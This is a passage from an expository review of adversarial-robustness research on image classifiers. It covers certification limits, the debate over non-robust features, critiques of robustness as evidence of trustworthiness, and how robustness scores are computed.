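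A proof also doesn't cover changes outside the budget, however harmless they look. For one set of problems in VNN-COMP, the designers translated camera movement into ranges of pixel values. This is an advance on arbitrary ℓ∞ changes, but the movements they allowed were around a hundredth of a millimetre. For the chatbot problems, the designers generated rewordings of each sentence, converted them into lists of numbers, and drew a box around the results. A proof covers everything inside the box, but a user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside it.

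A smoothed classifier with a certificate can also decline to answer. Cohen and colleagues have the classifier abstain when the vote is too close. An attacker can exploit this by moving the image almost as far as the certified radius, so that the two leading classes get nearly equal shares. The classifier then gives no wrong answer, but it may abstain, which can be just as bad for a system that has to act.

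Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so the network that is proved robust can differ slightly from the one that runs. Ladner and colleagues had to revise their rules because of this. Earlier rounds allowed for small rounding errors, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules specify one version of the software that runs the networks, which makes the results repeatable, but the organisers accept that borderline cases may come out differently elsewhere.

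The verifiers contain bugs too. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. False proofs are harder to catch than other errors, because the organisers normally discover them only if another tool finds a counterexample. So some problems have answers that their designers know in advance, or contain counterexamples that the designers have hidden from standard attacks. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to give a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, a forum that accepts a certificate also trusts the people who wrote the verifier.

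Last, somebody chose the property to verify. No verifier can establish that two brightness steps was the right perturbation budget for a tumour detector, or that the developer should have shipped a model with proofs for two-thirds of its test images. A person or a company has to defend those decisions about acceptable risk.

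## The view that robust models rely on features people recognise

Certificates and robust accuracy describe a model's answers, but some researchers argue that robustness is also evidence of how the model reaches them. Ordinary training teaches a model to use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns too faint for people to notice, and an attacker can reverse a faint pattern with a tiny change to the input. A model that withstands such changes must therefore rely on larger patterns that people can also see, such as outlines or edges. If that is right, a forum could ask why a robust model gave a particular answer and expect an explanation that makes sense.

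### One strong clue and ten thousand faint ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, invented a small classification task in which strong and faint patterns compete. The label y is +1 or −1, each half the time. One feature, x₁, matches the label 95% of the time. Every other feature follows a bell curve with variance 1, centred slightly above zero when the label is +1 and slightly below zero when it is −1. With 10,000 faint features and a mean of 0.03, the task is

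$$x_1=\begin{cases}\;\;\,y & \text{with probability } 0.95\\ -y & \text{with probability } 0.05\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{10001}\sim\mathcal{N}(0.03\,y,\;1)$$

A single faint feature is nearly useless, since its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 features leaves the mean at 0.03 but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The average then has the wrong sign only if it is more than three standard deviations from its mean, so a classifier that uses it is right about 99.9% of the time.

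An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every faint feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class. This is small relative to the standard deviation of 1, but it moves the average from 0.03 to −0.03, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The same budget can only reduce x₁ from 1 to 0.94, which does not change its sign, so a classifier that uses only x₁ keeps its 95% accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier for this task can be both highly accurate and robust. For example, a classifier with a clean accuracy of 99% has a total error of 1%. In 5% of cases x₁ is wrong, and the classifier is right in those cases only if it follows the faint features instead. It can therefore fail to follow them in at most a fifth of those cases. The attacker then takes the 95% of cases where x₁ is right and shifts the faint features to the wrong class. This makes them indistinguishable from the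 cases where x₁ is wrong, so the classifier follows the faint features, and is wrong, at least four-fifths of the time. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%.

More training data would not help, because the conflict is part of the task. Ordinary training favours the faint features, which together are more accurate than x₁, while adversarial training favours x₁. This plausibly explains why adversarial training changes what a model relies on and often lowers its clean accuracy somewhat. But it gives no reason to think that people would recognise x₁, which only has to be large compared with the budget.

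### Learning from wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for faint but useful features in real photographs. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. For a task with labels +1 and −1, a *useful, non-robust feature* is one for which

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0\qquad\text{but}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\;y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]<0$$

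where δ ranges over the permitted perturbations. The feature tends to agree with the label on ordinary images, but an attacker can make it tend to disagree. In the toy task, each faint feature scores 0.03 on the first measure and −0.03 on the second. The strong feature scores 0.90 and 0.84, so it is a *robust feature*.

Their main experiment had four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled images.
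2. Take each training image, say a dog, choose a target class, say "cat", and add a small perturbation that makes the classifier answer "cat".
3. Label the altered image "cat". It still looks like a dog, so the whole training set now appears mislabelled to a person.
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on these images, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The new classifier did much better than it should have if adversarial perturbations were meaningless quirks of the original classifier, because it would then have had nothing useful to learn. The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet simplified to a few broad classes.

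| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed target classes | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The most striking result is in the last row, where every class had its own fixed wrong label, so that all dogs might become "cats" and all cats "birds". A classifier that learned to link the shape of a dog with the label "cat" would have called every dog in the test a cat. The actual classifier scored 43.7%, when guessing gives 10%, so it must have learned from something in the perturbations that also occurs in real cats.

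Ilyas and colleagues concluded that standard image datasets contain highly predictive features that people cannot perceive, and that ordinary models use them. To a classifier, a tail or an ear is no more useful than a faint texture that predicts the label equally well. Models trained on similar data would learn the same fragile features, which would explain why an adversarial example made for one model often fools another.

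They also ran an experiment in the other direction. Starting from unrelated photographs, they adjusted each one until an adversarially trained model represented it internally the same way as a chosen training image. In principle, the resulting images contained only features that the robust model used. A new model trained on them without adversarial training had substantial robust accuracy, which suggested that the data were partly responsible for ordinary models' fragility.

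### The replies in Distill

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to respond, and in August 2019 it published six comments with answers from the original team. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but each replicated the relabelling experiment. The disagreement was mostly about what the result meant.

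In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations might also carry faint traces of robust features. To check, Goh trained a simple linear classifier on the altered images using only ten provably robust features. With random target classes, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, well above chance, so robust features may account for part of the original 63.3%. With fixed target classes, it reached 6.8%, below chance, and Goh accepted that non-robust features probably explain most of the accuracy in that version.

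A different objection was that the perturbations were unnecessary. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) briefly trained a model on CIFAR-10, used it to label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new model trained on these unaltered, wrongly labelled images scored 49.7% on the original test set. Wallace argued that a model's mistakes contain information about the model. If the first model labels a horse in a green field as a frog, the new model can learn to associate green backgrounds with frogs. On this account, the relabelling experiment indirectly copies the first model.

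Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples from which a new model could learn almost nothing about the true classes. The attack, described in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, pushes an image towards a wrong answer on one model while keeping ten other models' answers correct. It succeeded on the chosen model 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained model only 0.8% of the time, against 52.1% for ordinary projected gradient descent. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with these images and fixed target classes, the new model scored 2.5% on the true labels because it had learned the wrong labels from the visible objects.

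Nakkiran also showed that fragility can arise even when the data don't cause it. The task was to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with a tenth of the training labels wrong. A simple linear rule can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, but a deep network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels misclassified images after changes of 0.01.

The original team replied to these comments in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). They agreed that some adversarial examples are bugs and said they had never meant to deny it. They argued that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because useful non-robust features would remain. They accepted that the result could be called a kind of copying, provided that what passes from one model to the next is a set of features that work on real images. They also pointed out that Wallace's account cannot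 explain why the new model learned so little from Nakkiran's images, which the first model had also labelled.

After the exchange, the existence of useful non-robust features remained well supported. But the exchange weakened the inference from robustness to recognisable features, since a model may have learned sensible features and be fragile only because of bugs.

### Later explanations of fragility

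In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how much each cause contributes. They trained four more copies of a model from different random starting points and checked whether an adversarial example made for the original also changed the copies' outputs. An example that did so probably altered features that all the models had learned from the data, while one that did not exploited a bug in the original model. Weak attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 model often exploited bugs, while stronger ones mostly altered shared features. After a small rotation, crop, flip or change of colour, about 86% of images chosen to exploit bugs went back to their correct labels. Ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label about 95% of the time after the same changes.

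Adversarial training protected models from bugs and raised the budget an attacker needed to alter shared features to about 32/255. But Crawford and colleagues found that another training method, sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours parameters that can shift slightly without raising the loss much, protects specifically against bugs. A developer could therefore improve a model's robust accuracy without making it rely on more recognisable features, and no one could tell from the score alone.

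The companion experiment has held up less well than the relabelling one. When Crawford and colleagues repeated it at a budget of 8/255, ordinary training on the supposedly robust images gave a robust accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the images still contained non-robust features. Li, Wang and colleagues had already reported in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) that training on such images gives little protection against the attacks in AutoAttack.

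Li and colleagues also questioned how useful non-robust features are. They trained networks on robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 in four ways, one using labels and three using the images alone, for example by filling in hidden patches. They then measured how well a simple classifier performed using what each network had learned, compared with one using a network trained on the original images. Under the least favourable method, robust features kept 79% of the original performance and non-robust features 31%. Li and colleagues think of non-robust features as shortcuts for one type of training. This supports the case for robust features, which seem to hold information useful for more than assigning a particular set of labels.

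Gorton and Lewis (2025) offer a rival explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They build on the idea that a network represents more features than it has units by letting the features overlap, which is called *superposition*. Each feature then interferes slightly with many others. This does little harm on ordinary images, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many features slightly so that the interference adds up. In small artificial networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, more overlap made attacks easier, and adversarial training reduced the overlap.

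Nobody can measure superposition directly in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis used a proxy. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of image classifiers that differed in robustness. A sparse autoencoder approximates a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust classifiers more accurately. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this result to the older theory by proposing that adversarial training discards non-robust features because each one that an attacker flips adds to the loss.

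If superposition is the main cause, adversarial training may make a model's features easier to separate, which would help anyone investigating its decisions. But those features may not be ones that people would have chosen, or even have names for.

### Gradients, new tasks and neurons

More direct evidence about robust models comes from studying which changes to an image affect their outputs. A *saliency map* marks the pixels to which a model's output is most sensitive, and the simplest kind displays the gradient. Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, whereas those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible parts of the object. They also attacked the robust networks, allowing much larger changes to the image than in training, in one case 50 times larger. The altered images often looked like members of the wrong class.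 The same attack on an ordinary network produced what looked like a noisy copy of the original.

They reasoned that people ignore small pixel changes, so a network trained to ignore them too will be more like human vision. They described the experiments as exploratory, and the evidence was mostly pictures for readers to judge by eye. One would also expect the training method itself to produce some of the clarity in the gradients, because it penalises sensitivity to scattered small changes.

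*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in medicine. It compared two classifiers on a CT image of a right kidney. The robust classifier's saliency map concentrated on relevant anatomy and changed little after an attack, while the ordinary classifier's map looked almost like noise and changed markedly. The study also repeated the relabelling experiment on five medical image datasets. Models that could learn only from non-robust features scored 59% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%.

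Mouton and colleagues found that robust features were more dependable when image quality fell. On images altered by blurring, noise, contrast changes and similar damage, adversarial training raised accuracy from 25% to 46% for tissue slides and from 28% to 61% for retinal scans. Chest X-rays were the exception among the five collections. The researchers used small images and artificial damage, and they did not train the ordinary models on damaged images, which might have narrowed the gap.

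There is some evidence that robust features carry over to new tasks. In one of the Distill comments, Reiichiro Nakano looked at style transfer, in which a program redraws a photograph in the style of a painting by matching a network's internal representations of the two. This had worked well with VGG, an old network, but badly with the newer ResNets. Nakano found that an adversarially trained ResNet worked without special adjustments. Engstrom and colleagues then measured individual layers and found that VGG's early layers were almost as robust as those of the adversarially trained ResNet, and that more robust layers generally gave better results. This is encouraging, but judgements of how well a picture matches a painting's style are partly subjective.

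Experiments on people and monkeys provide a harder test. Researchers use a network to design images that should produce a certain output or internal response, then show them to a person or monkey. If the viewer's judgements or neurons respond as the network predicts, the network and the viewer must have something in common. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2023 in which images designed with adversarially trained networks affected human behaviour, and studies from 2022 and 2025 in which such images affected responses in the visual cortex of other primates. In 2026 Prince and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks gave stronger control over neurons than ordinary ones did.

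This is better evidence than tidy gradients, because a viewer's neurons are not affected by how the network was trained. But Reznik and colleagues point out that a partial match would be enough to produce such effects. In their test, which used images designed to make robust models disagree, each model matched people's choices only about half the time.

### From a recognisable feature to a contestable decision

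Suppose a radiologist disagrees with a classifier about a scan. If the classifier relied on the outline of an organ, the radiologist can look at the outline and argue that it is the outline of something else. If it relied on a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels, an accurate explanation would look like static to the radiologist, who would have no way to dispute it.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, nobody can expect explanations of it to be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They criticise methods that produce neater explanations of an already trained model, because these can hide features the model uses. In their view, developers have to build human preferences about features into the training. Tsipras and colleagues had more cautiously suggested that robust training could lead to models that are easier to understand.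 Mouton and colleagues extend the argument to a physician's trust, arguing that fragile, uninterpretable features make a decision harder to justify.

Even if all of this is right, a good explanation requires more than removing non-robust features. A feature can be robust and recognisable but irrelevant. If one hospital treats most of the serious cases and stamps its name in the corner of every scan, the stamp predicts serious illness, and no small change to the pixels will erase it. The stamp could easily play the role of x₁ in the toy task, in which case adversarial training would make the model rely on it more. Robustness still helps here, because a person who saw the stamp highlighted on a saliency map would know at once what was wrong. But the map shows only where the model is sensitive, so if it highlights a kidney, the radiologist still does not know whether the kidney's size, shape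 or brightness mattered.

To contest the decision, the patient or the physician must also receive the explanation, and somebody with the power to change the decision must consider the objection. Cooper and colleagues' argument about contesting a model's use does not help here, because it does not depend on which features the model uses. Showing that a model uses recognisable features therefore does not show that people can contest its decisions, unless there is also a procedure for doing so.

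It is also debatable whether a reason people cannot recognise is a bad one. According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), the prevailing view is that non-robust features are "spurious shortcuts". But *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion, considers the possibility that they are real regularities that people miss only because human eyes and minds are limited. It also notes that people asked to guess which label a computer would give to an adversarial image did better than chance on most of the images, so the patterns may be partly visible to people.

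A hospital may therefore have to choose between a model whose reasons staff can discuss and one that is more accurate on ordinary scans. Mouton and colleagues do not know which clinicians would prefer, and they suggest asking them about each use separately, in realistic clinical settings.

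## The view that robustness is a poor stand-in for trustworthiness

*Trustworthiness* is the usual term for the qualities people want in a model, including accuracy, robustness, fairness, privacy and understandable decisions. Critics doubt that robust accuracy is good evidence of the other qualities, or even of security. They argue that the standard tests imitate attacks that hardly anyone carries out, and that companies can often deal with real attacks more cheaply. Some also criticize the concept of robustness itself.

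Much of this criticism comes from inside the field. Ian Goodfellow, who helped devise the fast gradient sign method, co-wrote one of the main critiques.

### Attackers who need not be subtle

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty papers on defences assumed roughly the same attacker, who receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only within a small perturbation budget. Many of these papers cited security as their motive, often stressing that people would not notice the changes. Gilmer and colleagues therefore looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make unnoticeable changes, but found no convincing example.

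One of their scenarios concerns someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match on a platform that uses a model to compare streams with copyrighted broadcasts. The pirate can alter the video in any way that evades the model, as long as viewers can still enjoy the fight. The viewers are on the pirate's side and will put up with odd cropping, a wide border or a recording of a television screen. Pirates already use tricks like these, all of which change the pixels far more than the usual budgets allow, so a detector could have perfect robust accuracy at 8/255 and still miss every pirated stream.

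Another scenario is the doctored stop sign, which an attacker alters slightly so that self-driving cars fail to recognise it. But an attacker who wants a crash could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions lack signs they ought to have. Designers have to make cars safe in those conditions anyway, and a car that can cope with a missing sign is much less vulnerable to a subtly altered one.

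Other attackers have different constraints. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement but can write the message from scratch, so there is no original for it to resemble. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can show the camera anything.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested what happens when an attacker ignores the budget. They used Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier, which was trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. Other researchers had failed to break it within that budget, but its accuracy fell to 0% when Gilmer's team altered only the background and left the digit clear. The team then tried drawing a single line across each image at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the model and typically produced an error within six attempts.

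An attacker may be able to fool a model without altering any inputs, by submitting ordinary ones until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the *test set attack*. A model with a clean accuracy of 95% fails on about one in 20 inputs, and one with 89% fails on about one in 9. Adversarial training often lowers clean accuracy, so it can make this attack easier.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors and argued in a separate subsection that the number of errors usually matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. The fast gradient sign method picks out a tiny fraction of the possible changes, but those changes reliably fool most undefended models. This is a good objection, since a spammer who finds one dependable trick can use it repeatedly. Goodfellow suggested weighting clean and robust accuracy by how often attackers are likely to appear. In one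 comparison that the paper reproduces, a robust model was better than an undefended one only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of its inputs.

These scenarios show that a developer's claim of robustness can be precise, testable and true, yet have little to do with the harm people worry about.

### Managing the risk without a robust model

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) take the point of view of a company deciding whether a robust model is worth its cost. They review the research on attacks and the evidence that such attacks happen outside laboratories. They presented a revised version of the paper at a conference on AI and ethics in 2025.

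Their decision process starts with a simple calculation. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, but that the robust model errs no more often on attacks than on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

$$(1-p)(1-A)+p \;=\; 1-A+z,\qquad\text{or}\qquad z=pA$$

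The left side is the ordinary model's mistakes on normal inputs plus its losses from attacks, and the right side is the robust model's error rate. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, z is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having.

However, some errors cost more than others. A bank can often recover money it mistakenly lent to an honest customer, but a fraudster may have already moved the money to a country whose authorities will not help recover it. If an error caused by an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, the required accuracy falls to 86.3% by the same reasoning. Both thresholds favor robust models because they ignore the extra cost of training and the additional errors that real robust models make under attack.

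The answer depends heavily on p, which Raff and colleagues judge to be low for most companies. They think attacks by outsiders with limited knowledge of a model are realistic, but that attackers with full white-box access usually have easier options. For example, someone who could secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could more easily alter the patient's record. Raff and colleagues do not have measured attack rates to support these judgements.

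They also examined eight cases that others had presented as real or practical attacks, taken mainly from a public catalogue kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. Some involve stealing a model or its data, which robustness to altered inputs would not prevent.

| Case | Who was responsible | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless strings added to malware to evade the antivirus product Cylance | Outsiders who reported the flaw | A robust model |
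| Copy of Proofpoint's spam filter used to evade the original | Outsiders who reported the flaw | None, because other parts of the filter still worked |
| Face recognition data and code left exposed online | Outsiders who reported the flaw | Offline archive, watermarked working data, a robust model |
| Translation model copied by querying it | Academics | None, because copying the whole service would take too much effort |
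| Printed patch on a hat to avoid face recognition | Academics | Cropping, a varying threshold or a human check |
| Sound played to fool a voice identity check | Academics | Accepting only registered devices |
| Google's search results copied by Bing | Microsoft, according to Google, which Microsoft disputed | None |
| Face recognition fooled at a Chinese government tax office | Criminals | Fingerprints, in-person registration or cryptographic keys |

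The tax office fraud is the only clear case of criminals profiting from an attack on a model. The office used face recognition to approve invoices. The fraudsters stole photographs, used deepfakes to make the faces respond like live people, and obtained $77 million. Resistance to tiny pixel changes would probably not have stopped them, because they showed the system convincing images of the people it was meant to recognize.

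The Cylance case is a reason to make models robust. Anyone could buy the product and study it at leisure, and Raff and colleagues saw few good alternatives to making the model itself harder to fool. The attack resembles the one that Biggio and colleagues tried on PDF malware in 2013.

A list of known incidents is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because the victim of a successful evasion may never notice it. Companies could partly address this by following Raff and colleagues' advice to have experts carefully check a random sample of predictions, whether or not anyone suspects an attack. If 3,000 such checks found no attacks, a company could be 95% confident that attacks made up less than 0.1% of inputs, provided that the experts could recognise an attack.

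Companies can also require users to register before querying a model, add hand-written rules, and retrain regularly so that attacks designed for the old version stop working. To protect training data, they can cryptographically sign each item and its label, which would reveal any later tampering.

Raff and colleagues still recommend robust models for some organisations, particularly governments, banks and firms whose models go into other companies' products. They say these organisations should list the plausible attacks on each model, make the most exposed models robust, and reduce the remaining risk by changing how the organisation operates. They say other companies should at least plan for robustness in the long term, because attacking the model will eventually become the easiest route left as companies close off the easier ones.

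Some of these controls do more for accountability than a robust model would. Raff and colleagues mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was soon posting racist messages. Nobody at Microsoft had to approve what Tay learned before it went live. A review step would have given someone the chance to block an update and left a record of who approved each one. A court considering whether a company took reasonable care could ask for such records and for audit results. It might find the company careful or negligent regardless of how robust its model was.

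### No classifier is robust everywhere

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, object to the definitions that researchers use. A classifier κ is *locally robust* at an input v if it gives the same answer for every input within the budget:

$$\lVert x-v\rVert_p\le\varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \kappa(x)=\kappa(v)\quad\text{for all } x$$

A classifier is *globally robust* if this holds at every possible v. Izza and Marques-Silva prove that no classifier with continuous inputs can be globally robust, however small ε is, unless it gives every input the same answer.

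They illustrate this with a classifier that has one input and five training examples. The examples at 0, 0.3 and 0.4 belong to class 0, and those at 0.7 and 1 belong to class 1. Standard software learned a rule that gets all five right and switches class at about 0.6946. The closest training example, 0.7, is about 0.0054 away. A tester who checked only the training examples would therefore declare the classifier robust to any change smaller than 0.0054. But the slightest change to an input of about 0.6946 can flip its class.

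The general proof uses the same idea. The class must change somewhere on the straight line between two inputs that the classifier puts in different classes, and the inputs just before and after that point can be as close together as one likes.

Izza and Marques-Silva direct this argument at certified robustness. Cohen and colleagues had called a classifier certifiably robust if one could easily obtain a guarantee for "any input", and the verification competition VNN-COMP draws conclusions from a sample of images. Izza and Marques-Silva called such certification "futile" in 2023, but in a shorter version presented at a conference in 2025, they said only that it can be ineffective.

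The milder wording is more accurate. The theorem is correct, but it would also hold for a perfect classifier. If a picture of a panda gradually turns into a picture of a bus, the correct label has to change at some point. A proof about one patient's scan also remains valid when other possible inputs lie on the boundary between classes. The argument does refute the claim of a company that certifies some test images and then advertises its classifier as robust without qualification.

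For most purposes, the proportion of a model's actual inputs that lie close to a switch in its output matters more, and a test on a representative sample can estimate it. Izza and Marques-Silva anticipate this reply and answer that researchers infer what is representative from a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and that an unlikely input can still turn up. Their answer is a good reason to test again when conditions change but a weak reason to distrust sampling altogether, and a court would seldom need a guarantee for every conceivable input.

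Izza and Marques-Silva do see a use for robustness tools in producing explanations. Suppose a model rejects a loan application. An investigator begins with all the applicant's details fixed, then frees one of them, such as age, and uses the tool to check whether any permitted change to it would alter the decision. Age stays free unless such a change exists, in which case the investigator fixes it again. The investigator repeats this for every detail, letting the ones already freed vary too. The details still fixed at the end are enough to guarantee the rejection within the chosen budget.

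A similar procedure finds a set of details that could reverse the decision if they changed. Investigators can also use these methods to check whether any explanation includes a sensitive detail, such as the applicant's sex. That could be very useful to a forum, since it bears directly on why the model made its decision. The results are harder to use for images. In tests on handwritten digits, the sets of pixels that could change the answer averaged 360 of the image's 784 pixels, and each set took about three minutes to find.

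### The nearest failure and the likeliest failure

Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Robustness of Machine Learning Models Beyond Adversarial Attacks*, ask how often a model will change its answer when nobody is attacking it. Sensors produce noise, people make measurement errors, and software sometimes corrupts data. For an input x, the relevant quantity is

$$P=\Pr\big[f(x+z)\neq f(x)\big]$$

where z is a random disturbance of the kind expected for that input in use. Researchers often measure robustness by the distance from x to the nearest adversarial example, and Scher and Trügler show that this distance does not determine P.

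An input can be farther from its nearest adversarial example than another input is, yet random noise can change the classifier's answer for it more often. Suppose two inputs have two features each, and the noise in each feature is independent and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The first input lies 1.5 from a straight boundary, beyond which the classifier gives a different answer. Noise carries it across 6.7% of the time. The second input is at the centre of a circle of radius 2, and the answer changes everywhere outside the circle. Its nearest adversarial example is farther away, but noise in any direction can take it out of the circle. This happens 13.5% of the time, about twice as often as noise carries the first input across its boundary.

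Real disturbances also affect some features more than others. If a weather model is sensitive to temperature errors but the thermometer is accurate, that weakness may rarely matter.

Scher and Trügler compared the two measures on small datasets of flower measurements and radar signals. They made 10,000 randomly disturbed copies of each test input and counted how often the model's answer changed. The two measures ranked the inputs' robustness somewhat differently. Scher and Trügler invented the disturbances for illustration, so the experiment does not show how well either measure predicts failures in practice.

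They believe that their sampling method suits only models with few inputs. This seems too pessimistic, because the precision of an estimated percentage depends on the number of samples, not the number of features. Cohen and colleagues relied on this when they sampled noisy copies of whole photographs. Describing realistic disturbances to a photograph and detecting rare failures are harder. If none of 10,000 disturbed copies changes the answer, P could still be as high as 0.03%.

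A regulator deciding whether a medical device is safe enough needs to know roughly how often it will fail, which robust accuracy does not measure.

### A necessary test, but not a sufficient one

Carlini and colleagues agree with much of this criticism. They treat resistance to ℓp changes (such as ℓ2 and ℓ∞) as a simplified test that is necessary but not sufficient for security.

Their reasoning depends on how much the attacker can do. Let S be the set of small changes that the test allows and T the set of changes available to a real attacker. If T includes everything in S, then

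$$\text{robust accuracy against } T\;\le\;\text{robust accuracy against } S$$

because an attacker with more options can do at least as much damage. A model that scores 20% against small changes can score no more than 20% against the real attacker. A model that scores 90% could score anything from 0% to 90%. Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier did well within its budget and then scored 0% when Gilmer and colleagues changed the background.

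A forum therefore has good reason to question a developer whose model has a low robustness score, but a high score does little to justify ending the questions. This applies much more to deliberate attacks than to accidents.

A high robustness score may show mainly that the developer trained the model for that test. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and colleagues originally meant ℓp changes as an easy-to-evaluate toy problem, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder problems. By 2018, the most successful defences trained models directly for the chosen ℓp budget, and the resulting robustness did not seem to extend to other threat models.

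Such training sometimes has wider benefits. Mouton and colleagues found that it helped their models on most types of damaged medical images. But they had to test the models on damaged images to discover this, because they could not have inferred it from robust accuracy alone.

### When attackers lack fine control

Robustness to a set of perturbations is not even necessary for trustworthiness if some of those perturbations cannot reach the model in use. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers commonly assume, often without saying so, that attackers can set a model's inputs directly. This assumption is reasonable when someone uploads a photograph to a website, but less so when other software or a physical process comes between the attacker and the model.

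Network intrusion detection systems, for example, often judge traffic by summary figures, such as how long a connection lasted and how many packets and bytes it carried. An intruder who sends extra packets also changes the number of bytes and perhaps the duration, and the intrusion still has to work. An ℓ∞ attack that adjusts each figure separately may produce a combination that no real traffic could have, in which case the detector would fail the robustness test only on inputs that no intruder could send.

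Intruders also rarely have the information that the strongest attacks need. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that intruders cannot see a deployed detector's gradients and that such detectors are not built for outsiders to query. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence that anyone had used gradients to evade detection in a real intrusion. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) repeats their slogan, "Real attackers don't compute gradients."

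This does not make the detectors secure. According to *A No-Defense Defense*, the most practical attacks are simple changes to traffic that an intruder can make without knowing anything about the model. A company would learn more from testing its detector on traffic altered in these ways than from measuring its ℓ∞ robust accuracy.

Road signs are an intermediate case. An attacker can paint a sign but cannot choose the pixels in a car's camera, which vary with distance, angle and light. These difficulties seemed to protect object detectors, which have to find a sign in a scene as well as recognise it, until *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) demonstrated attacks on a standard detector, Faster R-CNN. The attacks also worked on another detector, YOLO 9000. Limited control over inputs may therefore protect a model only until somebody finds a way round it. *Security and Machine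 Learning in the Real World* (2020) still described it as unclear how the standard threat model applied to vision systems in use.

The claim that robustness is necessary is therefore strongest where attackers control the exact input the model receives. In other settings, a developer whose model scores poorly can reasonably question whether anyone could produce the inputs that caused the failures, though a forum would be justified in asking how the developer knows that nobody could.

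Supporters and critics could accept all of this and still disagree about how much a good robustness score shows. The score may be wrong even for the size of perturbation it covers, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) showed by defeating seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference. Even if the score is right, researchers dispute whether robust models also have other virtues, such as fairness or human-like judgement. A measure developed for images may not extend to language models, since changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Whether anyone is obliged to act on a robustness result, good or bad, is also an open question.

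## Whether a robustness score can be believed: attacks, AutoAttack and RobustBench

A measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true one, since an attack that fails may simply be a weak attack. To bring the limit closer to the true value, an evaluator who runs several attacks should count an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them:

$$\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a\in\mathcal A}\mathbf 1\big[f(a(x_i))=y_i\big]\;\le\;\min_{a\in\mathcal A}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[f(a(x_i))=y_i\big]$$

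Here 𝒜 is the set of attacks, a(xᵢ) is the i-th of n test images after attack a has altered it, and **1** equals 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 otherwise. The middle expression combines the attacks image by image, while the right one uses only the best single attack. If two attacks each fool the model on 40 of 100 images, and 20 of those images are the same, each attack alone gives a score of 60%, but together they give 40%.

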